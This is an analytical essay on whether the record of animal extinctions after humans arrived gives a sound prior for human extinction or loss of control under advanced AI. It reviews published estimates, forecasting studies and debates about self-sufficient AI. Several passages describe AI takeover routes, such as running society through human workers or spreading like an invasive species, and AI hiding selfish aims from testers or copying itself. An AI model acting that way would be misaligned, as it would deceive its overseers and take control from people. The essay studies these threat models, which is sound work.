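People may have grown more protective of other species as they gained wealth and knowledge. Early hunters may not have noticed a slow decline, but biologists can now track the last members of a species, and rich countries can pay to protect them. In the early twentieth century, European bison survived only in captivity, but more than 6,000 now live in the wild. Beavers and wolves have also returned to much of Europe.

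Wealth and knowledge have helped people protect wild species, but they have also increased the pressure on them. The mass of wild mammals fell by 70% during the same 170 years in which people became far richer. Industrial ships let whalers kill great whales in huge numbers. Governments banned commercial hunting only about 40 years ago, after most of the damage was done, and the whales have only partly recovered.

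Pressure on surviving species is still growing in some places. *Increase in wild animal consumption across Central Africa* estimates that people there ate 1.1 million tonnes of wild meat in 2022, equal to more than half the estimated total mass of mammals in the region's forests in 2000. Rich countries can also protect land at home while importing food and timber from places where forests are being cleared.

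Simkins, Sutherland and colleagues (2025) found in *Past conservation efforts reveal which actions lead to positive outcomes for species* that between 1980 and 2024, 1,220 species of amphibians, birds and mammals moved into a worse Red List category and 201 moved into a better one. Twenty-five went from the safest category to Critically Endangered, and none went the other way. People seem to have become more willing to prevent extinction, which often requires little land, but they seem much less willing to give back the space species would need to become common again.

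### Which outcome is most common

About 68% of the amphibians, birds and mammals in Simkins and colleagues' comparison are now in the Red List's safest category, Least Concern, and 24% are threatened with extinction. So species in general most often survive alongside humans without a high risk of extinction. But a widespread species can lose much of its population and still be listed as Least Concern.

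Species that people have seriously harmed appear more often to have lost land and numbers than to have died out. Among mammals, birds and amphibians, 24% of species are threatened, while about 6% of mammals and 12% of birds have died out since roughly 126,000 years ago. This comparison is rough because amphibians are in worse condition than the other two groups and raise the threatened share. But it also leaves out the many species that have declined without becoming threatened. The largest animals are the exception, since four fifths of megaherbivore species died out. The future of the remaining elephants, rhinoceroses and giraffes now depends heavily on human decisions.

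Loss of control is different from population decline, because it depends on who decides a species' future rather than on how many animals are left. Cattle are abundant but have almost no control over their future, whereas rats thrive despite great efforts to kill them. Nobody has counted how many species, like the gorilla, depend on human decisions for their survival.

Confusing extinction with loss of control can badly distort a forecast. Suppose that, of 1,000 species that meet a more powerful one, 60 die out, 240 survive but lose control of their future, and 700 live much as before. The chance of extinction is then 6%, and the chance of losing control, counting the extinct species, is 30%. Using one figure in place of the other would overestimate the risk of extinction, or underestimate the risk of losing control, by a factor of five.

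To turn the chance of losing control into a chance of extinction, a forecaster has to estimate how often a species that loses control then dies out, which is one in five in this example. That share can change with what the dominant species wants and how long it stays in power. Gorillas have survived so far, but people have had the power to wipe them out for only a short time.

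## Turning the record into a prior for advanced AI

A forecaster who wants a prior for AI needs one probability, or at least a narrow range. The animal record gives fractions ranging from the 81% of megaherbivore species that died out to the 0.04% of described species recorded as extinct since 1500. *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (Freitas-Groff, 2023) is the most explicit attempt to turn such fractions into a probability that superhuman AI will cause human extinction.

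### From half the megafauna to one in sixteen

The calculation starts from Anthony Barnosky's estimate that half of all megafauna species died out soon after humans arrived. Based on humans alone, the prior would be 50%. But humans are only one intelligent species, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions caused by the others. There are eight living great ape species, including humans, so the average great ape species has wiped out 50% ÷ 8 = 6.25% of megafauna species. Averaging over all 450 or so primate species gives 0.11%.

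Freitas-Groff repeats the calculation with other starting figures. For genera, the divisors are the four living genera of great apes and the 72 genera of primates.

| Starting figure | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna species lost | 50% | 6.25% | 0.11% |
| Megafauna genera lost | 67% | 17% | 0.93% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals lost | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
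| Mammal species projected to die out within 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

The paper also includes invasive mammals, which need not be intelligent but bring new abilities to the places they reach. Each predatory mammal introduced to an island adds roughly 0.6 percentage points to a bird species' chance of extinction, while each plant-eating mammal adds nothing. The paper's estimates range from 0 to 67%. For the first 50 years after the newcomer appears, their weighted arithmetic mean is 6.69% and their weighted geometric mean is 0.52%. Freitas-Groff describes the work as rough, and another part of the paper gives 8.24% and 0.91% for the same two means.

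Species are one of five reference classes that the paper uses for extinction:

| Reference class | Arithmetic mean, 50 years | Geometric mean, 50 years |
|---|---|---|
| Newly intelligent or invasive species | 6.69% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 3.94% | 2.78% |
| Products with serious defects | 2.29% | 0.06% |
| AI systems so far | 0.07% | 0.14% |
| Other extinction threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

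The figure for inventions comes almost entirely from an assumption, because no invention has caused human extinction. Freitas-Groff uses a standard neutral starting point, the Jeffreys prior, which adds half an extinction and one extra trial to the record. Nine threatening inventions and no extinctions then give 0.5 ÷ (9 + 1), or 5%. The absence of extinctions is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be left to record one. The animal record avoids this problem, since people can count the extinctions of other species.

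Across all five classes, the arithmetic mean is about 4% and the geometric mean is about 0.03%. The species class has the highest arithmetic mean, and Freitas-Groff concludes that the more weight we give to what humans did to animals, the more we should worry about AI.

### Testing the steps

The starting figure of 50% counts every loss after humans arrived, whatever its cause. By the continental estimates above, 42% to 86% of the lost large-mammal genera would have survived without people. If the same range applies to species, the 50% falls to 21–43% and the 6.25% falls to 2.6–5.4%.

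Dividing by eight makes a much bigger difference. The 6.25% is the product of two probabilities: a 1-in-8 chance that a randomly chosen great ape is the kind of species that wipes out others, and a 1-in-2 chance that a given large animal dies out when such a species arrives. Fossils provide evidence about the second probability, but the first depends on how many harmless species one includes in the class, and superhuman AI is not a random draw from that class. Someone who expects AI to resemble humans more than gorillas in its ability to spread and use many kinds of resources should divide by less than eight.

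The other seven apes are also a poor test, because they have lived among the same animals for a long time. The division counts them as seven arrivals that did no harm, but most of them never reached new territory the way people reached Australia.

Freitas-Groff counts only living species, to avoid including very short-lived ones, but this leaves out about 17 other named species of *Homo*. If none of them caused an extinction, adding them would raise the divisor from 8 to 25 and lower the result to 2%. That assumption is doubtful, since early hominins may have helped wipe out large carnivores in East Africa. The extinct human species also matter as victims, because the two known to have met *Homo sapiens* both disappeared.

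The choice of mean can change the answer by more than a factor of ten. The arithmetic mean of three of the estimates, 50%, 6.25% and 0.11%, is 18.8%. To get the geometric mean, Freitas-Groff converts each probability into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not. The three odds are 1, 0.067 and 0.0011, and the cube root of their product is 0.042, which is a probability of 4%. A single zero would make the result zero, so Freitas-Groff replaces zeros with the next smallest estimate.

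Which mean is better depends on what the estimates represent. If they come from rival theories of the risk, only one of which is correct, the overall probability is the arithmetic mean, weighted by one's confidence in each theory. A 10% chance that the true risk is 50% makes the overall risk at least 5%, however small the other estimates are. The geometric mean makes more sense for several people's noisy guesses about the same thing. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) uses it to combine the odds of two forecasters who disagree.

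Freitas-Groff's estimates look more like rival theories, so the arithmetic mean seems the better choice. But the mean depends heavily on the highest estimates. Giving the 67% figure a tenth of the weight would produce a mean of 6.7% even if every other estimate were zero. And 67% is a share of genera, which is a poor guide to the fate of a single species.

The last step converts the time humans took into the time AI might take. People needed thousands of years to eliminate the megafauna, so if time is measured in years, the chance of extinction in the first 50 is close to zero. Freitas-Groff also measures time in computation. He estimates how many calculations all human brains had performed by the time the megafauna died out, then uses Ajeya Cotra's forecasts of computing power to estimate how soon AI could perform as many. The estimated chance that it could is about 25% within ten years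 and 100% within 50, so by this measure the full 6.25% applies after 50 years. Giving the two measures equal weight reduces it to 3.1%.

The paper describes giving its clocks equal weight, which should make its 50-year mean for extinction about half its mean for the newcomer's whole lifetime. The 50-year mean is actually three quarters of the lifetime mean, so the computational clock seems to have received more weight than the paper describes.

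The amount of computation done by human brains is a doubtful guide to how quickly extinctions happen. Fewer than about 2,500 people wiped out the moa in roughly two centuries or less, while most of Africa's large mammal species survived alongside far more people for far longer. The outcome depended on how fast people killed animals compared with how fast the animals bred, and neither rate depends directly on the number of calculations in human brains.

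### Share of resources

Freitas-Groff separately estimates how much of other species' resources a newly capable species takes. The inputs include the share of land that people use (half) and the share of animal biomass made up of people and domestic animals (4%), again averaged over apes or primates. Over 50 years, the arithmetic mean is 5.99%, more than 400 times the geometric mean of 0.014%, so the result depends mostly on which mean is used.

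Freitas-Groff uses the 69% decline from an earlier edition of the Living Planet Index as an input and also extrapolates it backwards to get 91%. The decline does not belong among the inputs because the index doesn't measure the share of animals lost or the share of resources taken.

When Freitas-Groff combines all the reference classes, the expected share of human resources under AI control is 16% to 26%, far higher than the probability of extinction. The gap comes from the classes other than species, such as the share of resources that governments and companies control and forecasts of how much work machines could do. Within the species class, the arithmetic mean for extinction is slightly higher than the one for resources, so the gap is not support from the animal record for the milder, loss-of-control version of the second species argument. Control in this sense also includes good outcomes,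 since AI could manage resources on people's behalf.

### Many victims, one newcomer

About 160 species of large mammals died out, but these extinctions are weaker evidence than 160 independent cases would be, because all the species met the same newcomer, humans. If people had been less numerous or had eaten only plants, many of the 160 would have survived.

Statisticians have a standard way to measure how much information such a sample contains. The average of n independent results has a variance (a measure of its uncertainty) of σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single result. If every pair of results has a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average rises to σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n. A smaller number of independent results would have the same variance, and that number is the effective sample size:

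effective sample size = n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ).

A correlation of 0 means that one species' fate provides no information about another's, and a correlation of 1 means that they all live or die together. With 160 species and a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 160/80.5, or about two. Adding another 160 species that survived would leave it at about two, because it can never exceed one divided by the correlation, which here is two.

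| Correlation | Effective number of cases among 160 species |
|---|---|
| 0 | 160 |
| 0.01 | 62 |
| 0.1 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 |

Nobody knows the right correlation. To measure it, we would need several newcomers as intelligent as humans, so that we could check whether species that met the same newcomer had more similar fates than species that met different ones. The 0.5 is only an illustration, but even a correlation of 0.1 removes most of the apparent evidence.

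A forecaster should be less confident when the record contains fewer independent cases. If half of 160 independent species died out, a 95% interval for the underlying rate would run from about 42% to 58%. If one of two died out, it would run from about 6% to 94%, using the same neutral prior that Freitas-Groff used for inventions. The central estimate is 50% in both cases, but the second interval excludes few possible rates.

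Human arrivals in Australia, the Americas and the Pacific islands are fairly independent tests of what people do to large animals. But they add little evidence about what happens when something much more intelligent appears, because the arriving species was the same each time.

### What the killers had in common

One can also look at everything that has caused extinctions, rather than averaging over intelligent species, and ask whether AI resembles it. *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, by the Berkeley AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt, takes this approach, starting with disasters among humans. Since 1500, 11 wars, famines and epidemics have each killed at least 1% of the world's population within a decade, which works out to about a 2% chance of such a disaster each year. Larger disasters were rarer in proportion to their size, so those that killed 10% of the population had about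 a 0.2% chance of happening each year. This gives a base rate of 5% over 25 years.

Steinhardt then reviewed extinctions of other species, partly to understand why most predators don't cause any. The danger is greatest when the victims have not evolved alongside the killer and the killer can live on something else, as with human hunters and the chytrid fungus. A disease can also outlast its victims if it survives for a long time outside a host.

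Humans had both of the dangerous traits, and could also coordinate, use tools and live almost anywhere. Steinhardt finds that AI shares several of these features: it can copy itself, adapt quickly to new data and probably learn to coordinate in larger groups than people can, and humans have had no chance to adapt to it. But none of the many earlier new technologies has directly caused a disaster of this size. Steinhardt personally estimates that AI adds 10 percentage points to the 5% base rate.

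These numbers are for a disaster that kills a tenth of humanity, so they are not a prior for extinction. The 10 points are a judgement, not based on a count of cases. Steinhardt also writes that about 34% of all mammals died out in the Late Quaternary, but the best estimate for all mammal species is 5.8%. Freitas-Groff applies nearly the same figure only to large and medium-sized mammals, which is probably correct. Steinhardt's mistake does not affect the 5%, which is based on human deaths.

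A list of traits shared by species that caused extinctions does not by itself give a base rate, because harmless newcomers may have the same traits. Steinhardt's discussion of harmless predators partly addresses this, but nobody has measured what fraction of newcomers with all the dangerous traits caused extinctions. The analysis also leaves open whether more intelligent species often drive less intelligent ones to extinction. The closest study Steinhardt found was Dembitzer's, which concerns the victims' intelligence.

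The traits are more useful as evidence for adjusting a prior. Suppose 90% of the newcomers that caused extinctions had a broad diet, compared with 30% of those that caused none. Learning that a newcomer has a broad diet should then triple our estimate of the odds that it will cause extinctions.

### From prior to posterior

The updated probability, after one has taken the evidence into account, is the posterior. Bayes' rule gives it most simply in odds:

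posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the outcome will happen, divided by its probability if the outcome won't happen. In the broad-diet example, it is 90% ÷ 30%, or 3.

A prior of 6.25% is equivalent to odds of 1 to 15. If a forecaster sees evidence about AI that is three times as likely in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that is not, the odds rise to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17%. If the evidence is only a third as likely in a world heading for catastrophe, the odds fall to 1 to 45, or about 2%.

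| Prior | Prior odds | After evidence three times likelier under catastrophe | After evidence three times less likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 75% | 25% |
| 6.25% | 1 to 15 | 17% | 2.2% |
| 0.11% | 1 to 899 | 0.33% | 0.04% |

Someone who starts at 6.25% needs three independent pieces of evidence of this strength to pass 50%, while someone who starts at 0.11% needs seven. Two people can therefore agree completely about what current AI systems do and still reach very different probabilities, only because one divided by 8 and the other by 450.

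A forecaster can easily count the same evidence twice. For example, a forecaster might learn that an AI deceived its testers and then read a second report of the same test. Multiplying the odds by 3 for each report would raise the probability from 6.25% to 38%, but the second report adds almost nothing, so the probability should stay near 17%. The choice of reference class can cause the same error. If a forecaster uses the human figure of 50% because AI, like humans, can spread widely and adapt quickly, those traits are already counted and should not raise the probability again.

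### Forecasters who used the record

Species extinctions influence forecasts of AI risk. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters (people with a strong record of predicting world events). After eight weeks, the median probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation) by 2100 had fallen from 25% to 20% in the worried group and risen from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics.

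Rosenberg and colleagues attribute part of this gap to different starting assumptions. The sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly. The worried group started from the idea that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, such as large mammals on most continents. "Often" is accurate here only if one counts the species that went extinct, since humans are the only more intelligent species in the example.

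One worried participant lowered a forecast from 22.9% to 17.5% after finding the extinction record less bleak than expected. That is a fairly small change, equivalent to seeing evidence 1.4 times as likely if no catastrophe is coming as if one is. The study describes the record both as extinctions of non-human species after humans arose and as extinctions of other species of *Homo*. These are very different reference classes, and it is unclear which one the participant used.

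Others in the worried group rejected base rates altogether. One thought base rates were of little use if AI was going to transform the economy, and another preferred to argue directly about how AI works. The two groups also disagreed widely about loss of control. They were asked by what year AI would have at least as much power over humans as humans had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

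The institute's larger tournament in 2022 had 169 participants. Superforecasters gave a median 0.38% chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100, and AI experts gave 3%, according to a summary by Hadshar and the institute. The main arguments listed in the summary are mostly about when advanced AI will arrive, how it could kill everyone and whether it would have a reason to, and they do not include species extinctions. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views.

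### The dispute over outside views

Forecasters take the "outside view" when they start from a reference class instead of the details of the case. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo argued in 1993 that the outside view is much more likely to produce a realistic estimate than reasoning from the details, if both are done with equal skill. Philip Tetlock, who studies superforecasters, found that the best of them usually start from a base rate and then adjust it.

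Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn about AI, objected in the post *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*. Much of the post, as Freitas-Groff summarises it, is about people who use a reference class to end a discussion. Defenders of the outside view can dismiss any argument about the details as an intuition that base rates are supposed to correct, because the outside view can work even when it feels wrong. Freitas-Groff replies that a reference class should start the conversation, and encourages readers to adjust the results.

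A related complaint is that the method turns into "reference class tennis". One side compares AI to humans arriving in America, the other compares it to earlier inventions, and each keeps responding with a new comparison. They end up choosing classes by intuition, which they would have relied on anyway. Freitas-Groff answers that some classes are more plausible than others, that the spread of estimates still suggests a reasonable range, and that the exercise shows which comparison someone must rely on to reach a very high or very low number.

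The last of these replies is the most convincing. A range of 0 to 67% excludes almost nothing that people believe about AI. But it is useful to know that a prior of 50% requires treating AI as a second *Homo sapiens*, and that 0.11% requires treating it as an average primate, because people can then argue about those assumptions. A wide range also counts against extreme confidence in either direction, as one of the worried participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study pointed out.

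The outside view's success elsewhere only weakly supports using it here. Superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions that closed within two years, where they could learn from their mistakes. Forecasts of human extinction provide almost no such feedback. The superforecasters' median forecast gave humanity a 99.6% chance of reaching 2100, and the experts' gave it 97%, so survival to that date would favour the superforecasters by a likelihood ratio of only 1.03.

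### Stating such a prior openly

Since the evidence doesn't support a single number, it helps to give a lower and an upper figure and explain the gap. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, illustrates this with a die. One side certainly has a star and three others might, so the chance of rolling a star is between 1/6 and 4/6. The gap comes from ignorance about the die, and CSET argues that ignorance, more than randomness, is the main kind of uncertainty in AI risk.

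A forecaster could state a prior from the animal record as follows:

1. Define the outcome, the period and the condition. Human extinction within 50 years of the first superhuman AI is a different event from loss of control, and from extinction by 2100 whether or not anyone builds such an AI.
2. Name the reference class, with a reason for choosing it other than the number of species that died. Large mammals that met a newcomer might qualify because humans, like them, are large and breed slowly.
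3. Give the share that died out and correct it for other causes. For megafauna species, 50% becomes roughly 21% to 43%.
4. State the chance that AI is the kind of newcomer that wipes out species, and say that it is a judgement. With Freitas-Groff's 1 in 8, the prior is 2.6% to 5.4%. With 1 in 2, it is about 11% to 22%.
5. Say how many independent newcomers the estimate is based on. If the answer is one, keep the whole range and do not report decimal places.
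6. List each piece of evidence about AI with its likelihood ratio, leave out anything already used to choose the class or the chance in step 4, and apply the ratios to both ends of the range. Evidence three times likelier under catastrophe would turn a range of 3% to 22% into about 8% to 46%.

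## How advanced AI differs from an arriving human population

The record of animal extinctions is a good guide to AI only if AI could kill people in the ways that arriving humans killed off animals. Human newcomers hunted animals, took their land, changed their surroundings and brought rats, cats and diseases. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* (2023), Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues argued that AI does not threaten people in any of the ways that one species has wiped out another.

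They name three such ways: competing for resources, hunting or over-consuming, and changing the climate or habitat. They argue that AI does not compete with people for resources, because people supply its energy, raw materials and chips, and that it cannot physically hunt anyone. They also argue that people control AI's effect on the environment, because people decide how many data centres to build. A superintelligent AI, meaning one better than people at almost any cognitive task, would presumably understand that it needed people, as people need plants for oxygen, and would try to keep them alive.

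Richards and colleagues accept that this could change if machines ran everything from the mines to the chip factories. But they expect full automation to take a long time, and think people could intervene at each major step towards it.

The point about dependence fits the animal record well, since the people who wiped out the moa had other food. As long as AI cannot run without people, it would destroy itself by killing them all. How reassuring this is depends on how long AI will need people.

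### How long AI will need people

In *Self-sufficient AI*, published in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Cotra (2026) calls a population of AIs self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself after every human had died. To do this, machines would have to repair power stations, mine quartz, turn it into chips and build more robots. Cotra wrote in January that AIs might become self-sufficient within five years and were more likely than not to do so within ten.

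In their 2026 debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree mainly about the physical world. Lee puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%, and his median estimate is 50 years. Humanoid robots still lack the touch and fine control of a human hand, and they wear out quickly. Chip factories also rely on knowledge that nobody has written down. If everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, Lee suggests, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, even with all the machines and textbooks.

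Cotra replies that the robots' main weakness is probably their software, which is improving quickly. Companies would profit from training AI on the work that limits chip production, so AI could learn much of the unwritten knowledge. Very capable AI might also do without humanoid robots by designing tiny machines that copy themselves, as bacteria do.

Cotra mentions about 10,000 humanoid robots a year, and Lee imagines a world with 100 million to a billion. By a rough calculation, if production starts at 10,000 and doubles every year, the total passes 100 million in the 14th year and a billion in the 17th, even if no robot breaks down. If production triples every year, the total passes 100 million in the tenth year. Cotra's ten-year forecast therefore requires that production more than double each year, that far fewer robots be enough, or that another kind of machine be used.

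Self-driving cars offer some support for both sides. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee says the driverless-taxi company Waymo now basically has working technology. But its software already handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and it was very hard to predict how long the remaining cases would take. Lee expects Waymo to need years more before most taxis are driverless. Richards and colleagues were right that AI depends on people, as it still does in late 2026. Their prediction that full automation is unlikely "for the foreseeable future" is much less certain.

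AI's dependence on people also protects them from extinction more than from losing control. Cotra points out that AI could take over while people still did essential physical work. Lee agrees that AI could in theory run a society by watching people through cameras and instructing them through earpieces, perhaps a decade or more before robots could replace them. Lee thinks this would take tens of millions of workers and hopes they would refuse. But being needed doesn't guarantee control, since people depend on cattle and cattle have no say in what happens to them.

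The checkpoints are useful only if people notice them and are willing to stop. Cotra expects a confusing period in which robots and AI do most of the work and nobody is sure whether the remaining human workers could be replaced. Each company would also have a reason to automate a little more before its rivals did.

### Testing each route

People killed moa and mammoths for food. AI does not eat, so killing for use is the part of the animal record that applies least to it. It could still kill people for other reasons, such as to stop them from interfering. Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, examined how AI might cause human extinction and discussed this in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* According to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*, RAND found that extinction was possible but extremely difficult to bring about. It found that nuclear war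 and climate change were unlikely routes and that pandemics were a bigger threat.

Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI would not need to kill everyone at once, because it could take as long as it liked once it had secure control. This is a good objection, because hunters took centuries to wipe out many species and never needed a plan to kill them all at once. But it assumes that AI has already gained control, which is harder to show.

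Richards and colleagues accept that AI with autonomous control of weapons of mass destruction could kill huge numbers of people, and say that governments should not build such systems. They also consider whether AI could manipulate people into deploying weapons for it, and propose teaching people to recognise manipulation, as companies already do with phishing emails. That seems too weak a defence against an AI far more persuasive than a human scammer.

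Competition for land and energy is a more plausible route, at least once AI no longer needs people. *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future*, a 2023 opinion piece in Scientific American, describes two hypothetical countries run by AI in which people no longer do useful work. One devotes itself to its people's comfort, while the other spends more on technology and resources. If their economies start out equal, and the generous country's grows by 8% a year and the other's by 10%, the less generous economy is about six times as large after a century. It could then take over its neighbour, so people could lose out without anyone hating them.

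The same article gives some reason for hope: old ways of life often survive the arrival of new ones. Bacteria are still everywhere, long after animals and plants evolved. Machines do not need oxygen or organic food, so they might mine the outer planets and leave the Earth to people. But people, unlike bacteria, are large and breed slowly, like the animals that fared worst when humans arrived.

AI could also harm people by changing their environment. Richards and colleagues note that AI's carbon emissions were minuscule in 2023 compared with those of construction and transport. The more serious long-term concern is a self-sufficient AI industry that keeps expanding. Cotra expects that its AIs might have to adapt to heat and pollution from their own factories, and people would have to live with both. The Late Devonian plants, which Richards and colleagues cite as proof that extinctions do not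 require intelligence, also show that extinctions do not require conflict. But people can live in a wide range of environments, so ordinary pollution would be more likely to reduce their numbers than to kill them all.

Their list leaves out introduced organisms, which have contributed to more recent extinctions than hunting has. The closest equivalent would be an engineered virus, which is one reason to take the pandemic route seriously. AI itself could also spread like an introduced species. TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species* reports the concern that AI able to copy itself efficiently would eventually divert energy and other resources that people need to survive.

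The philosopher Maarten Boudry answers that computer viruses have been spreading since the 1980s without bringing down civilisation, and he expects the security industry to oppose runaway AI just as constantly. Computer viruses do show that defenders can adapt, but they are a poor test of evolving AI. They cannot plan, and natural selection can do little to change most of them. An earlier paper by Boudry and a co-author gives most computer viruses as an example of things that reproduce without any source of variation.

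### Whether AI will have an animal's drives

Animals compete for food, territory and mates because their ancestors did so successfully. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that a similar process will make AI selfish. Hendrycks calls behaviour selfish if it helps a system spread at the expense of others, whether or not the system intends this. A male lion that kills another male's cubs is selfish in this sense, although it does not know that it is spreading its genes.

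The biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions that are enough for natural selection: individuals must differ, later ones must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI meets all three because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones, and copy those that succeed. Hendrycks expects competition to favour systems with weaker ethical constraints. An AI with the rule "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one that never breaks the law, so it will tend to earn more for its owner.

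Hendrycks appeals to the Price equation, which describes selection without mentioning genes. If copies are faithful, it becomes

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z)/w̄.

Here z is how strongly each system shows a trait, such as selfishness, w is the number of copies it leaves, and z̄ and w̄ are the averages. Cov(w, z) is positive if systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Selection therefore makes AI more selfish only if selfish systems leave more copies, which Lewontin's conditions do not guarantee.

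In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich centre their reply on this. They accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but point out that dogs do too. People chose which dogs could breed and killed or excluded many of the aggressive ones, so selection produced obedience instead of selfishness. Developers likewise decide which AI systems to copy, change or delete, and because they can think ahead, their selection can work very differently from selection in the wild. AI companies also borrow ideas from one another and redesign whole systems at once, whereas animals mostly inherit small changes from their parents.

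Suppose a slightly selfish design performs well enough that it would leave 10% more copies than an obedient one, but developers delete any copy they catch misbehaving. If they catch a share q of the selfish copies in each generation, the selfish design leaves 1.1 × (1 − q) copies for every copy of the obedient one. It spreads if q is below about 9% and dwindles if q is higher. On these assumptions, Hendrycks is right if testing is poor, and Boudry and Friederich are right if it is reasonably good.

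Against Hendrycks's argument that competition erodes safety, Boudry and Friederich note that flying and nuclear power both became safer in competitive industries because customers and regulators punished failures. But they acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate, since it has far more uses and even its makers do not fully understand how it works. Airlines were also able to learn from crashes that killed hundreds of people, which would be impossible after an AI failure that killed everyone.

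The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels renewed the argument in April 2026. They distinguish AI that people breed from AI that evolves in the open without human control. Even controlled breeding might go wrong. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they expect people to select AI for greater cognitive ability, which could weaken human control over it. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) add that testers can judge complex AI only by its behaviour, so they may miss rare but catastrophic failures. If a system fails once in a million tasks, 10,000 tests have about a 1% chance of exposing the fault. If users then give it ten million tasks a day, it will fail about ten times a day.

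Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, answers that dog breeders also judged animals by their behaviour, since they knew nothing about genes. But a dog could not work out what its breeder was testing for and behave well only during the test. An AI might. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would hide selfish aims only if it already had some, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. This is a fair criticism of the evolutionary argument. It is less reassuring about AI in general, because training could produce bad aims in some other way, and they say they have not ruled this out.

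Boudry also argues that apparent deception by a language model serves no real interest, because the model's survival does not depend on deceiving anyone. That may be true, but an AI that only imitates a deceptive person can still mislead its testers.

Researchers have continued to develop both positions. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) sides with Boudry and Friederich, arguing that selection for usefulness makes AI submissive and inclined to flatter its users. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models a trade-off in which serving people slows an AI's own reproduction but helps people support AI. In this model, selection can favour a mix of aligned behaviour (serving people) and self-directed behaviour or, under some conditions, no alignment at all.

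Much depends on who selects the AI systems. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) notes that people will at first decide which systems receive computing power, but that AI already plays a growing part in designing its successors. Boudry and Friederich expect such AIs to plan their own development rather than undergo blind selection. But nothing would guarantee that the AIs selected for obedience to people.

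Both sides agree that AI would be dangerous if it competed and reproduced without human supervision, which Boudry and Friederich call "going feral". Müller and colleagues think this could be close, citing experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions or by exploiting weaknesses in other computers. Boudry, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), considers it further away. For now, Boudry and Friederich have the better account of how AI develops, so it would be a mistake to assume that AI will have the drives of a wild animal. But they also point out that "domesticated" does not mean safe. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could select AI for its ability to kill.

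### Conflicts that end short of extermination

Very different creatures rarely fight until one is extinct, which is a more general reason for optimism. Gelada monkeys in Ethiopia let wolves hunt rodents among them, and the wolves leave the young monkeys alone. People protect bees because they pollinate crops, keep away from jellyfish and largely ignore plankton. A more capable AI would find it easier to kill people, but it might also find it easier to cooperate with or avoid them, so on this view greater ability alone does not make extermination more likely.

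The examples are accurate, and most species have survived alongside humans. But the conclusion does not follow, because greater ability need not make every option easier by the same amount. People can also easily avoid jellyfish, which do not live on land that people want. People live on much of the best land and control the power stations, so an AI that wanted either could not easily ignore them. Even indifference can be deadly, since people have wiped out many species without meaning to.

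Cooperation lasts only while both sides have something to offer. Working horses were valuable until engines replaced them. Boudry and Friederich quote the novelist Samuel Butler, who predicted in 1863 that people would become to machines "what the horse and the dog are to man". Horses and dogs still exist in large numbers, but people control their breeding. A similar future for humans would count as survival in a tally of extinctions, but as a loss of control under the milder version of the second species argument.

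*Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes an even closer partnership suggested by the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg, in which people and AI might one day function as a single evolutionary individual, much as two ancient microbes merged to form complex cells. They regard the idea as speculative. Such a merger would have drawbacks as well as benefits, because the descendants of one of those microbes can no longer live on their own.

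Boudry similarly notes that parasites almost never kill off their host populations. This is true of parasites that need a particular host, but the chytrid fungus probably wiped out many frogs because it could survive in other species. AI that needs people resembles the first kind of parasite, but that dependence would no longer protect people if the AI became self-sufficient.

### Which way each difference points

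Some differences between AI and human newcomers make the animal record look too pessimistic as a guide to AI, and others make it look too optimistic. The direction and confidence level given below for each difference are judgements.

| Difference | Effect on a prior from animals | Confidence | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI needs people for power, chips and repairs | Lowers the risk of extinction, but has less effect on loss of control | High now, low beyond about ten years | Robots could end the dependence |
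| AI does not eat people | Lowers it slightly | High | It could kill for other reasons |
| People design AI and can see it coming | Lowers it | Moderate | Tests miss faults, and rivals may not stop |
| AI learns from human writing | Lowers it slightly | Low | The writing includes deception and cruelty |
| Copying AI is quick and easy | Raises it | High | Copies need chips and electricity |
| AI may improve faster than people can adapt | Raises it | Moderate | Factories and robots take time to build |
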